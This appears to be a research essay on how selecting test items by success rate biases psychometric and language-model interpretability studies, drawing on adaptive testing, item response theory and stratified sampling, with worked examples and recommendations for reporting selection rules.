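Factor analysis of right-or-wrong answers can appear to show several abilities where only one exists. Suppose that 95%, 90%, 10% and 5% of test-takers solve four items, and that everyone who solves a harder item also solves all the easier ones. A single ability then determines every answer. Yet the two easy items correlate at 0.69, as do the two hard ones, while an easy and a hard item correlate at 0.11 at most. The correlations fall below 1 because two yes-or-no variables can correlate perfectly only if their averages are equal. An ordinary factor analysis would find one factor for the easy items and another for the hard ones.

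Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?* describes a 1941 study by J. P. Guilford of a test in which people compare the pitch of two tones. The ten parts of the test differed only in how far apart the tones were, but Guilford found three factors that corresponded to difficulty and accepted them as distinct abilities.

The standard remedy for yes-or-no items is the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates the correlation between the continuous variables assumed to lie behind the answers. *smartcor* (2026) reports simulations in which a true correlation of 0.8 appeared as about 0.59 in the yes-or-no data, even when both answers were equally common. The tetrachoric estimate removed this bias. The psychologist Brian O'Connor warns that one version of parallel analysis can still retain factors that merely group items with similar distributions.

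The same artefact could mislead researchers who cluster items by a model's internal activity. Suppose they switch off 100 attention heads one at a time and record whether the answer to each item changes. If every item depends on the same heads to the same extent in logits, an answer with a large logit margin will change only when they switch off one of the strongest heads, while an answer with a small margin will change for many heads. Clustering these records would separate the items by margin, and researchers could mistake the clusters for one mechanism for easy items and another for hard ones. Recording the change in logits would avoid the problem in this case. If only yes-or-no records are available, researchers could simulate them from a single mechanism, keeping each item's actual margin, and check whether the same clusters appear. Sharma and colleagues did the equivalent for subject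 labels.

### From many models to one

With many test-takers, researchers can separate difficulty from ability because weak and strong test-takers attempt the same items. A single model is only one test-taker, so its success rate on an item determines only a(θ−b). A rate of 73% fits an item with a discrimination of 1 that lies one unit below the model's ability, and also an item with a discrimination of 2 that lies half a unit below. The second item is four times as informative about ability, but further attempts by the same model would not reveal the difference. As Takayama and Shimizu explain, repeated queries to one model may reduce noise but do not add independent test-takers.

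The probability P also has a different meaning in most of this work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked each model each question once, at temperature zero, so P describes the share of models of a given ability that succeed. It need not resemble any one model's success rate over repeated attempts. If half of the models always answered "Yes" to Luo and colleagues' logic puzzles and the other half always answered "No", every puzzle would have a success rate of 50% across the population but 0 or 100% for each model.

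Language models are also less independent than students. Many of the 6,544 entries that Takayama and Shimizu used are variants of the same few families, and models derived from Mistral formed a visibly separate group in the results. Treating related models as independent makes the item estimates look more precise than they are. The estimates can also be unstable when there are few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating items in the AdvBench benchmark. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Using statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

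Fitting an item response model involves selecting items by success rate. If every test-taker fails an item, there is no upper limit on its estimated difficulty. Sharma and colleagues therefore removed 85 questions from a set of 513 because none of the 29 models they tested had solved them. The remaining questions measured ability most precisely for models of moderate ability, and precision fell sharply in the range of the two or three strongest.

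## What adaptive testing learned about choosing items by performance

Test items are most informative when their difficulty is close to the test-taker's ability, which the test designers don't know in advance. An adaptive test therefore estimates ability after every answer and uses the latest estimate to choose the next item. Over decades of running such tests, psychometricians have found several ways that selecting items by performance distorts results. Interpretability researchers who select tasks from an intermediate band of success rates face some of the same distortions.

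### One test, step by step

The designers start with a pool of calibrated items, meaning items whose difficulty and discrimination they have already estimated from other people's answers. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The computer makes a provisional estimate of the test-taker's ability.
2. Among the unused items, it chooses the one with the highest Fisher information at that estimate.
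3. The test-taker answers, and the computer updates the estimate.
4. The computer repeats these steps until the standard error falls below a limit or the test reaches a fixed length.

In an invented example, the pool has an item at every tenth of a unit of difficulty, all with a discrimination of 2. The designers assume abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ability estimate is the most probable value given this assumption and the answers so far, and the test stops when the estimate's standard error falls below 0.45.

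| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Right | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Wrong | 0.65 | 0.42 |

At the final estimate, an item of difficulty −2 would have information of 0.02, compared with about 1 for a well-matched item.

An adaptive test steers almost everyone towards getting half the items right, so the test-taker's three out of five means little by itself. The score depends on how difficult those items were. Similarly, if researchers choose tasks from a separate band of intermediate success rates for each model, both models will succeed on roughly half of their own tasks, even if one is much stronger.

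### Adaptive tests for language models

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to track language models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They calibrated the items of six benchmarks on results from 102 models. They then tested six other models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. For comparison, they also drew items at random and scored the models on them by either accuracy or estimated ability.

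| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Rank error is the average distance between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark for the same skill. Fluctuation is the sum of the sizes of all changes between successive versions, divided by the overall change, so a curve that rises steadily scores about 1. Most of the improvement in rank error came from estimating ability instead of accuracy. Adaptive selection mainly reduced fluctuation and, with 500 items, hardly affected rank error.

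Adaptive selection also avoided mislabeled questions. A 100-item test drawn at random from MMLU contained 0.75 mislabeled items on average, and an adaptive test contained 0.01. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models are no more likely to be marked right, so the item has low discrimination and the procedure rarely selects it.

The same preference can exclude sound items that models approach differently. On Luo and colleagues' yes-or-no logic puzzles, for example, two models had opposite habits of answering. If such habits are unrelated to overall ability, these puzzles will also have low discrimination, and an adaptive test will rarely include them. That helps when ranking models, but an interpretability researcher would lose the items that reveal the habits.

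Items that none of the 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so these ratings cannot distinguish between the items when a stronger model is tested. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regular recalibration. They also estimate a separate ability for each benchmark, because statistical models with several abilities, or with one ability for all benchmarks, gave worse results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety benchmarks. Both papers produce scores, which do not show how a model reached its answers.

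### Items that seem more informative than they are

An item's information rises with the square of its discrimination, which test designers can only estimate. When they choose the items with the most estimated information, they tend to choose those whose discrimination they have overestimated by chance. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance.

Wim van der Linden and Cees Glas studied the problem in 2000, using items from an English test for Dutch schools. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012) summarize their results in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*. The tests favoured items calibrated on small samples, which have the largest estimation errors. In some conditions, ability estimates were even less accurate when the pool was large relative to the test, presumably because a large pool contains more overestimated items.

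Olea and colleagues simulated adaptive tests based on a Spanish test of English grammar. When they calibrated the items on 500 simulated people, the typical error in discrimination was 0.25, and the average discrimination was 1.30. An item of average discrimination overestimated by 0.25 appears 42% more informative than it is, since (1.55/1.30)² = 1.42. With a pool of 788 items, more than 90% of the items given to some test-takers of middling ability had overestimated discrimination, compared with about half under random selection. The adaptive tests appeared about 30% more informative than they were over much of the ability range, and close to 40% more in the worst case. Calibrating on 1,000 people reduced this to 12 to 24%.

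For test-takers in the middle of the range, however, the ability estimates were about as accurate with the smaller calibration sample as with the larger one. The main harm was false confidence in the scores. Fink and colleagues report that large calibration errors can also bias the scores, by 0.3 standard deviations or more at the extremes, and make a test stop too early.

Stopping a test too early is a particular concern for language models, because 102 models is a small calibration sample. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues used the standard error to decide when to stop, and the test took from around 20 to over 80 items depending on the stage of training. If they overestimated the discrimination of the chosen items, some of these tests were too short. Their comparisons at fixed test lengths don't have this problem.

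Test designers can reduce this overstatement in several ways. They can ignore discrimination and choose the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimated ability. In simulations by Olea and colleagues, this almost eliminated the overstatement but made the ability estimates less accurate. Starting with nearly random items and gradually giving more weight to information reduced the overstatement without that loss of accuracy. Designers can also calibrate the pool twice, using one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score them. Fink and colleagues had the most success with a Bayesian method that treats each item's parameters as uncertain throughout the test.

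Interpretability researchers capitalize on chance when they resample every sentence in a trace and report the one with the highest importance. If all 144 sentences in a trace have the same true effect, and their estimates have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will exceed the true effect by about 0.13 on average. When Du and colleagues tested steps separately, most of those selected on one half of the rollouts failed on the other. Choosing sentences with one half of the rollouts and measuring their importance with the other is equivalent to calibrating test items twice. Measuring separately matters more in interpretability than in testing, because an ability estimate can stay accurate when item parameters are wrong, but the importance of the selected sentence is often the finding.

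### Narrow content

Fisher information does not account for subject matter, so if the algebra items in a pool discriminate best, an adaptive mathematics test may consist mostly of algebra. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)* describes a similar concentration in a questionnaire on health-related quality of life, which used a few items very often and many not at all.

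Designers respond with content constraints, such as a minimum number of geometry items. Van der Linden (2005), in *Capitalization on item calibration error in computer adaptive testing*, explains that such constraints are hard to meet when the computer picks one item at a time, because they apply to the whole test. The spiralling method moves between categories in proportion to the number of items required from each. The shadow-test method assembles a complete test before every choice. This test is the most informative one at the current ability estimate that meets all the constraints and includes the items already given. The computer then gives the most informative unused item from it. *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* uses this approach to limit how often each item appears, with negligible effect on the accuracy of the ability estimates.

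Selecting tasks from an intermediate band can narrow content in the same way. Suppose a benchmark has 500 algebra problems, 25 of them in the band, and 100 probability problems, 50 of them in the band. Probability makes up 17% of the benchmark but 67% of the selected problems. Researchers could set quotas by subject, as test designers do, but quotas work best when the important categories are known in advance, as they are for a mathematics test based on a school syllabus. In an interpretability study, researchers may still be trying to discover the important categories, such as the families of addition problems that Sun found in Gemma, which depended on the lengths of the two numbers.

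### Recalibration from matched test-takers

Test designers regularly replace items and need to estimate the difficulty of the new ones. Answers from the adaptive test itself are a convenient source of data, but hard items go mainly to strong test-takers and easy items to weak ones, so both have success rates near 50%. Designers therefore have to infer an item's difficulty from the abilities of the people who saw it.

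In *Effect of Missing Data in Computerized Adaptive Testing on Accuracy of Item Parameter Estimation*, Wang and Harris (2012) simulated 20,000 people and 1,300 items. When they calibrated the items on everyone's answers, the estimated difficulties correlated 0.9999 with the true ones. They then kept only the answers to items near each person's level. With short tests, a widely used calibration program made easy items look harder than they were and hard items look easier. The bias shrank as tests got longer. The simulation matched people to items by their true ability, which is unknown in a real test, so the size of the bias may differ in practice. As a remedy, Wang and Harris mention placing new items near the start of the test, before the computer has a good estimate of ability, so that a wider range of people see them.

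Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration*, tested a method even closer to selecting tasks from an intermediate band of success rates. In their simulations, the computer chose the item whose predicted success rate was closest to 50%, while also balancing the three abilities the test measured. No items had been calibrated beforehand, so the computer estimated their difficulties during the test. When each item measured one ability, a random phase followed by adaptive selection improved the difficulty estimates, but adaptive selection from the start made them worse because it used the items very unevenly. When items measured several abilities, adaptive selection generally helped.

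Errors in individual items usually have little effect on people's scores. Lunz and Bergstrom (1995), in *Item Recalibration and Stability*, found that recalibrating items generally changed ability estimates little. Claims about the items themselves are less robust, and interpretability researchers make similar claims when they say how a mechanism varies with difficulty. If all their items have success rates of 25 to 75%, they can estimate a trend within that range but can't tell whether it continues outside it. Test designers can study a wider range because test-takers of different abilities see different parts of the pool and overlapping items connect the results, whereas a study of one model has no measurements of the items outside its range.

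### When unanswered items can be ignored

Each test-taker sees only a small part of the pool, and their own answers determine which part. This doesn't bias the estimate of ability if the choice of items depends only on answers that enter the analysis. The probability of the answers x and the chosen items i, given ability θ, is

∏ P(xₜ | θ, iₜ) × ∏ P(iₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where t counts the steps of the test. The second product does not contain θ. In the invented test above, anyone who answers the first three items right, right and wrong receives a fourth item of difficulty 0.6, whatever their ability. The choice of that item therefore adds nothing to what the three answers already revealed. Statisticians call such unanswered items missing at random, and Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, showed that adaptive testing meets this condition.

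The argument can fail if the choice of items also depends on other information about ability. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, distinguish internal selection, based on earlier answers in the test, from external selection, based on information such as a pupil's education level. The analysis has to include external information too. *Violations of ignorability in computerized adaptive testing* (2006) examines what happens when the analysis doesn't account for a test's use of such information, or for people going back and changing their answers. The bias in ability estimates was small when the item parameters were already known, but calibrating items from the same data produced biased estimates.

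Even when the condition holds, it justifies only the ability estimate. At the final estimate of 0.65, the item response model predicts a 99.5% success rate on an item of difficulty −2. This prediction relies on other people's answers to that item and on the assumption that one ability governs both easy and hard items.

Selecting items by a recorded screening result also satisfies the formal condition. If researchers run the model ten times on every item and measure step importance only on items with three to seven successes, the recorded counts alone determine which items they measure. They could therefore use measured items with five successes to estimate step importance on unmeasured items with five successes. But they have no measured items with zero or ten successes. To estimate importance on those, they need a model of how importance changes with success rate, and the study provides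 no data outside the band to test that model.

### Staircases and judgments of confidence

Experimental psychologists often adjust difficulty during an experiment for the same reasons test designers do. In a common staircase procedure, the task becomes harder after two right answers in a row and easier after an error. The two adjustments balance when the chance of two right answers in a row is one half, which means a success rate of about 71%.

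In *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, Rahnev and Fleming (2019) examined whether a staircase affects estimates of how well people judge their own accuracy. They reanalysed data from 31 people who had decided which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For each person, they compared three sets of trials: those at the most frequent contrast (122 on average), those at that contrast and its two neighbours (320), and all 500.

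Accuracy was similar in the three sets, but five measures of metacognitive ability all rose as the range of contrasts widened. For example, the probability that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one was 0.034 higher over all contrasts than at a single contrast, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.047 higher. The differences remained when Rahnev and Fleming compared equal numbers of trials.

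An extreme case shows why. Suppose half the trials are impossible to see and half are obvious, so a person is right 50% of the time on the impossible trials and always right on the obvious ones. If they are confident only on the obvious trials, they will be more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one with a probability of 0.83, counting ties as half, even though they have no idea which of their guesses were right.

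The same thing happens when researchers test whether a probe can predict a model's success. Bulut's rebuilt probe, for example, predicted success across problems but not across repeated attempts at the same problem. Selecting only problems with intermediate success rates reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If success rates are spread evenly between 25 and 75%, a predictor that knows only each problem's success rate will still reach an AUROC of about 0.67 across problems. A staircase experiment can avoid this by using trials at a single contrast. Interpretability researchers can go further and repeat exactly the same problem, since a model can attempt it each time without memory of earlier attempts.

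### Selecting people after the experiment

In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) criticizes a common method in studies of unconscious perception and learning. Researchers measure how much a stimulus affects each participant's behaviour and how aware the participant is of it. They then select the participants who score at or below chance on awareness. If the stimulus still affects these participants' behaviour, the researchers conclude that the effect was unconscious.

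Shanks simulated 200 participants whose awareness and performance scores had a correlation of 0.28. The average performance score was 101, where zero meant no effect. Participants with awareness scores of zero or less still averaged 64 (95% confidence interval 43 to 85) because of regression to the mean. *Progressing, not regressing* explains that some participants in the selected group noticed the stimulus, which affected their behaviour, but had low awareness scores because of measurement error.

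Testing awareness for the whole group does not help if the test is too weak to detect it. Shanks cites a review by Vadillo and colleagues of 67 experiments on implicit learning, none of which found significant awareness. Combined, their results showed a small but clear awareness effect (0.16 standard deviations, interval 0.10 to 0.22).

Researchers who study items that a model "cannot solve" risk the same mistake, because some items with no successes in ten attempts have a true success rate above zero. If a mechanism is partly active on the selected items, they might conclude that it operates even where the model cannot succeed, when the activity actually comes from items that the model sometimes solves. They can check by sampling the model again on the same items and seeing which ones it solves. Psychologists have a harder time doing this because their participants may learn or tire during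 repeated testing.

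## Study designs that cover the whole range of success rates

A study limited to tasks with intermediate success rates has no data on most of the benchmark. Researchers can fill this gap by also measuring a modest number of tasks that the model never, rarely, usually or always solves. Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling: they divide a population into groups, sample each group separately, and weight the results by group size.

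### The procedure

1. Define the target population, such as all sound problems in a benchmark, attempted by one model with a fixed prompt, temperature and token limit.
2. Estimate success rates by running the model, say, ten times on each item.
3. Divide the items into strata by number of successes, such as 0, 1–2, 3–7, 8–9 and 10, so that each extreme has its own stratum.
4. Draw items at random from every stratum.
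5. Generate fresh rollouts for these items and make all measurements on them.
6. Report the result and the number of items for each stratum.
7. Multiply each result by the stratum's share of the population, and add them up.

With only ten attempts per item, some items will end up in the wrong stratum. These errors blur the differences between strata, but they don't bias the total, because researchers define the strata by the recorded counts and know what share of the benchmark has each count.

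Fresh rollouts prevent regression to the mean from biasing the results. Zhou and colleagues studied how often a model loses a right answer by continuing to reason. They chose 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer, without regard to how the trace ended. At 12 of these points, the original trace went on to a wrong answer. Anyone reusing those 12 traces would conclude that the model always loses the answer there, but it kept the answer in 47.9% of fresh rollouts from those points.

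If new rollouts are too expensive, or only published traces are available, researchers can split each task's existing attempts in half, using one half for selection and the other for measurement. They can then swap the halves and average the two results, so that every attempt contributes to the measurement. Splitting makes the success-rate estimates used for selection coarser, because a task with ten attempts has only five for assigning it to a stratum.

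### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, and a mechanism is most common on those with intermediate success rates.

| Stratum | Successes in ten | Share of benchmark | Items with the mechanism | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 0 | 10% | 10% | 1 point |
| Rarely solved | 1–2 | 5% | 40% | 2 points |
| Sometimes solved | 3–7 | 10% | 70% | 7 points |
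| Usually solved | 8–9 | 15% | 40% | 6 points |
| Always solved | 10 | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Total | | 100% | | 22% |

The mechanism appears in 22% of all items, but a study of the middle stratum alone would report 70%. Sampling every stratum equally without weighting the results by stratum size would give 34%.

The standard error of the weighted figure is √(Σ W²p(1−p)/n), where W is a stratum's share of the benchmark, p is the frequency of the mechanism in it, and n is the number of items sampled from it. The table compares five ways to divide 200 items among the strata.

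| Design | Middle items | Standard error, all items | Standard error, middle stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | 2.9 points | about 10 points |
| 40 from each stratum | 40 | 3.2 points | 7.2 points |
| In proportion to stratum size | 20 | 2.6 points | 10.2 points |
| 80 always solved, 30 from each other stratum | 30 | 2.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Most precise for the total | 26 | 2.5 points | 9.0 points |

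Equal samples give the best estimate of the middle stratum, but their estimate of the total is slightly worse than a simple random sample's because only 40 items represent 60% of the benchmark. The fourth design estimates both better than a simple random sample does.

A proportional sample is more precise than a simple random one because the number of items from each stratum does not vary by chance. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains this by splitting the total variance into variance within strata and variance between strata. Stratifying removes the variance between strata, which is 23% of the total in the example.

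Drawing equal samples from each stratum can help more when the quantity being estimated depends on rare items. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulated test of a text classifier on data where few passages belong to the topic. Recall is the share of those relevant passages that the classifier finds. Drawing 60 passages from each of ten strata and reweighting them made the variance of the recall estimate almost three times smaller than under random sampling.

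The last design in the table samples each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. Researchers don't know the standard deviation in advance, so *ReLE* (2026), a system for evaluating Chinese language models, estimates the variation from a pilot sample of 5% of each stratum and then concentrates on strata where results vary. A small pilot can miss the variation. In a stratum of 100 items, the pilot has only five, and if a mechanism appears in 10% of the stratum, all five will lack it nearly 60% of the time. The estimated variation is then zero, and the stratum gets no further items. Researchers can prevent this by setting a minimum sample for every stratum.

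### What weights can recover

In the equal design, each of the 6,000 always-solved items has a 1 in 150 chance of selection, so each one selected represents 150 items. Each selected middle item represents 25. Inverse-probability weighting applies this idea to any sample with known selection chances. The estimated frequency is

(1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the number of items in the population, yᵢ is 1 if the mechanism appears in sampled item i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is that item's chance of selection. With the expected numbers from the example, the sum is 2,200, which is 22% of 10,000.

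The formula cannot correct for items that have no chance of being selected. A study of the middle stratum alone excludes 90% of the benchmark. Finding the mechanism in 70% of the middle items then implies only that the figure for the whole benchmark is between 7%, if the mechanism appears in none of the other items, and 97%, if it appears in all of them. Adding just ten items from each of the other strata to 40 middle items gives an estimate for the whole benchmark with a standard error of about 6 points.

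Without such samples, researchers have to assume that excluded items resemble selected items that share some property with them. Pan and Pan tested this assumption on their arithmetic problems. They estimated the chance that GLM-5.3 would solve a problem from its number of editable operations, and weighted each solved problem by the inverse of that chance. A solved problem with one operation received a weight of about 1.5, and one with eleven operations about 3.8. The weighting removed only about a quarter of the selection gap, because compliance differed between solved and unsolved problems with the same number of operations. Among problems with five operations, the model complied on 50% of solved problems and 35% of unsolved ones. Pan and Pan could check this only because they had also measured compliance on the unsolved problems, and they recommend using all traces whenever possible.

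### Measures that work at the extremes

Sampling items from the extremes is useful only if the measure can detect an effect there. Accuracy usually can't detect one, so researchers need another outcome, and each alternative changes the research question.

A logit difference has no floor or ceiling, but it measures how much a component shifts the model's preference between two answers, not whether the component determines the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends this metric partly because it can detect components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Such components are likely to matter on items the model fails.

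This measure can also mislead on failed items. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model indiscriminately, which makes the wrong answer less likely. If the right answer trails by 4 logits and the damage moves all answers closer together, it may then trail by only 1. The patch appears to have helped by 3 logits although it restored nothing. Patching random components of the same size would show how much of the gain comes from general damage. Researchers can also check whether the right answer wins, though Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy and similar all-or-nothing measures better suited to confirming a finding than to searching for one.

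For long reasoning traces, researchers can keep the text fixed and compute the logit difference at the final answer. This leaves out any effect that comes from changing what the model writes next, which may be most of the total effect.

Researchers can also use the model's own answer as the target, as de Varda and colleagues did for arithmetic. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for a task where a model states its confidence using one of ten categories, such as "Highly likely". The measure is the logit of the category the model originally chose minus the average logit of the other nine. It works whether or not the original choice was accurate, but it helps explain why the model gave that answer, not why the answer was right. On a failed item, a component that promotes the error will score as highly as one that promotes the right answer on a solved item. To distinguish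 the two, researchers can report how much each component supports both the model's answer and the correct one on failed items. If a model gives a different wrong answer on every attempt, they also have to decide which one to explain.

Researchers can also vary difficulty by editing items within one task family, which keeps the subject and format constant. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, generated short proof problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The simplest problems, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, need only one rule. The others require combining rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" when nothing is known about r. They identified components that were in the circuit for a combined problem but not in the circuits for its parts. In one model, removing these components lowered accuracy on the five combined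 tasks from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%. Accuracy on the matching simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher.

The model solved nearly all problems of both kinds before the removal, so the experiment shows how the circuit changes with the structure of a proof, not with the success rate. An edit may also change more than difficulty. In Pan and Pan's data, GLM-5.3 was least accurate on problems with eleven operations, but it complied more often on these than on problems with three to eight. They suggest that the longest problems may contain more simple chains and fewer branches. A finding from edited problems therefore may not hold for problems that are hard for other reasons.

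### Two studies that checked their own selection

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict how a prompt edit will change a model's behaviour. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in 1 of 30. An AI agent read the original exchange and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read the model's activations did not improve the agent's predictions.

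For the main analysis, Karvonen and colleagues kept only cases with a concrete cause, a reproducible result and an edit that changed one thing. These filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294. The filters could have hidden a benefit if the tools helped mainly with vague causes, so the researchers repeated the analysis on all 4,433 claims and still found no benefit from the tools.

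Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. On the filtered claims, these models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same exchanges. On the unfiltered claims, they did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033 in AUROC, mostly because of claims with vague causes.

The unfiltered set was still selective. The behaviour had to occur in at least 30% of the original responses, and the edit had to change its frequency by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15. The check therefore does not cover rare behaviours or edits with moderate effects.

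Zhou and colleagues measured how often a trace reaches the right answer early but ends with a wrong one. They ran one trace on each of 367 problems from the three hardest levels of MATH-500, and this happened in ten of them. They then took a quota sample of 80 problems, including all ten affected ones, and ran each four more times.

| Sample | New traces | Right answer lost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
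| Quota sample, unweighted | 320 | 4.7% | not reported |
| Quota sample, weighted | 320 | 3.2% | 1.0–6.4% |
| All 367 problems | 2,936 | 3.4% | 2.4–4.5% |

The quota sample contained 4.6 times the natural share of affected problems, which explains its high unweighted rate. Weighting brought the estimate close to the result for all problems, but the interval remained wide because the affected group had only ten problems. Zhou and colleagues had specified in advance that their main estimate would come from the larger study.

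The larger study also showed that the model tends to lose the answer on particular problems, which the quota sample had left unclear. In the quota sample, the failure recurred on only three of the ten affected problems. With eight new traces per problem, the failure occurred in 23.8% of traces on the ten affected problems, compared with 2.1% on problems where the first trace had kept the right answer. The complete set required nine times as many traces as the quota sample and still excluded the two easiest levels of the benchmark.

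### Costs and the case for a narrow sample

The compute needed to cover every stratum depends mainly on the measurement. Resampling a 144-sentence trace with 100 rollouts per sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did, takes 14,400 rollouts. In the example benchmark, researchers would need to screen about 400 items to find 40 with intermediate success rates.

| Design, one trace per item | Screening rollouts | Measurement rollouts |
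|---|---|---|
| 40 intermediate items | 4,000 | 576,000 |
| 40 intermediate items and 10 from each other stratum | 4,000 | 1,152,000 |
| 40 items from each of five strata | 10,000 | 2,880,000 |

In the last design, researchers screen 1,000 random items instead of all 10,000. This saves 90,000 rollouts and raises the standard error of the total only from 3.2 to 3.3 points, even though the researchers have to estimate the size of each stratum.

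Studies can also combine a quick measure on many items with a slower one on a few. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) does this for texts that people would otherwise score by hand. The method averages a model's predicted scores over all texts, then corrects the average using the prediction errors on a hand-scored subset. With the subset alone, the variance was 3.31 times that of scoring everything by hand. Adding the predictions reduced this to 2.55, and stratifying the subset reduced it to 1.93, or 1.88 with the best allocation. An interpretability study could similarly use logit differences on every item and full resampling on a stratified subset, if the two measures are closely related.

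A narrow sample is better when the claim doesn't depend on how often something happens. One well-tested example is enough to show that a mechanism exists. Developing a new measure requires items with large effects, and comparing successes with failures on the same problem requires problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. A narrow sample also helps researchers find the cause of a rare failure. In Zhou and colleagues' complete data, ten problems produced 40% of the traces that lost a right answer, so those ten are a good place to start.

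A broader study can also use an intermediate band as an extra check. In a version of their experiment that used a reasoning model, Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the tools had failed only because the agent already predicted well without them. They repeated the comparison on the 65% of cases where the agent's estimate without tools was between 25% and 75%. The agent's AUROC was 0.78 on these cases, compared with 0.87 overall, and the tools still did not help.

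In each case, the claim should specify which items were selected. A study that tests only problems that its model solves 25 to 75% of the time can claim that planning sentences strongly affect the answer on those problems, but it needs data from other strata to claim this about problems in general.

### What to report about selection

Readers can judge a selection rule only if they know the target population, the number of items left after each filter, and the number of attempts and settings behind each success rate. They also need to know whether researchers fixed the rule before seeing the results, and whether the final measurements reuse the screening rollouts. Publishing the excluded items also helps, because others can then apply different filters. Karvonen and colleagues released their unfiltered claims and their filter code.

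Every stratum should appear in the results, even if it is empty. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for repairing programs that run on graphics chips, sorts 208 tasks by how six models performed on them. All six solved 12 tasks, three to five models solved 48, one or two solved 57, and none solved 91. The paper also reports an empty category, for tasks that all six solved only after several tries. These categories describe the models as a group, so they can't replace each model's own success rates. GPT-5.4 solved 94.7% of the tasks that only one or two models solved, and MiniMax, which was not among the six, solved only half of the tasks that all six solved.

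A study that reports a rate also needs to report the number of cases in which the event could have happened. Zhou and colleagues found no lost answers in 120 traces on AIME problems, but the model had reached a right answer early in only 12 of them. No losses in 12 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%.

Studies need to state how they handle missing responses, because these may be more common on hard items. Pan and Pan counted them as failures to comply. Leaving them out instead reduced the selection gap by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

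Researchers who compare circuits between strata have more choices to report. Sheng and Fu recommend stating how researchers extracted the circuit, scored components and broke ties, and how much overlap they would expect by chance. When Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in two models, many heads had tied scores. The overlap was 0.67 when they broke ties by the order the heads were listed in, and 0.03 when they broke them at random.
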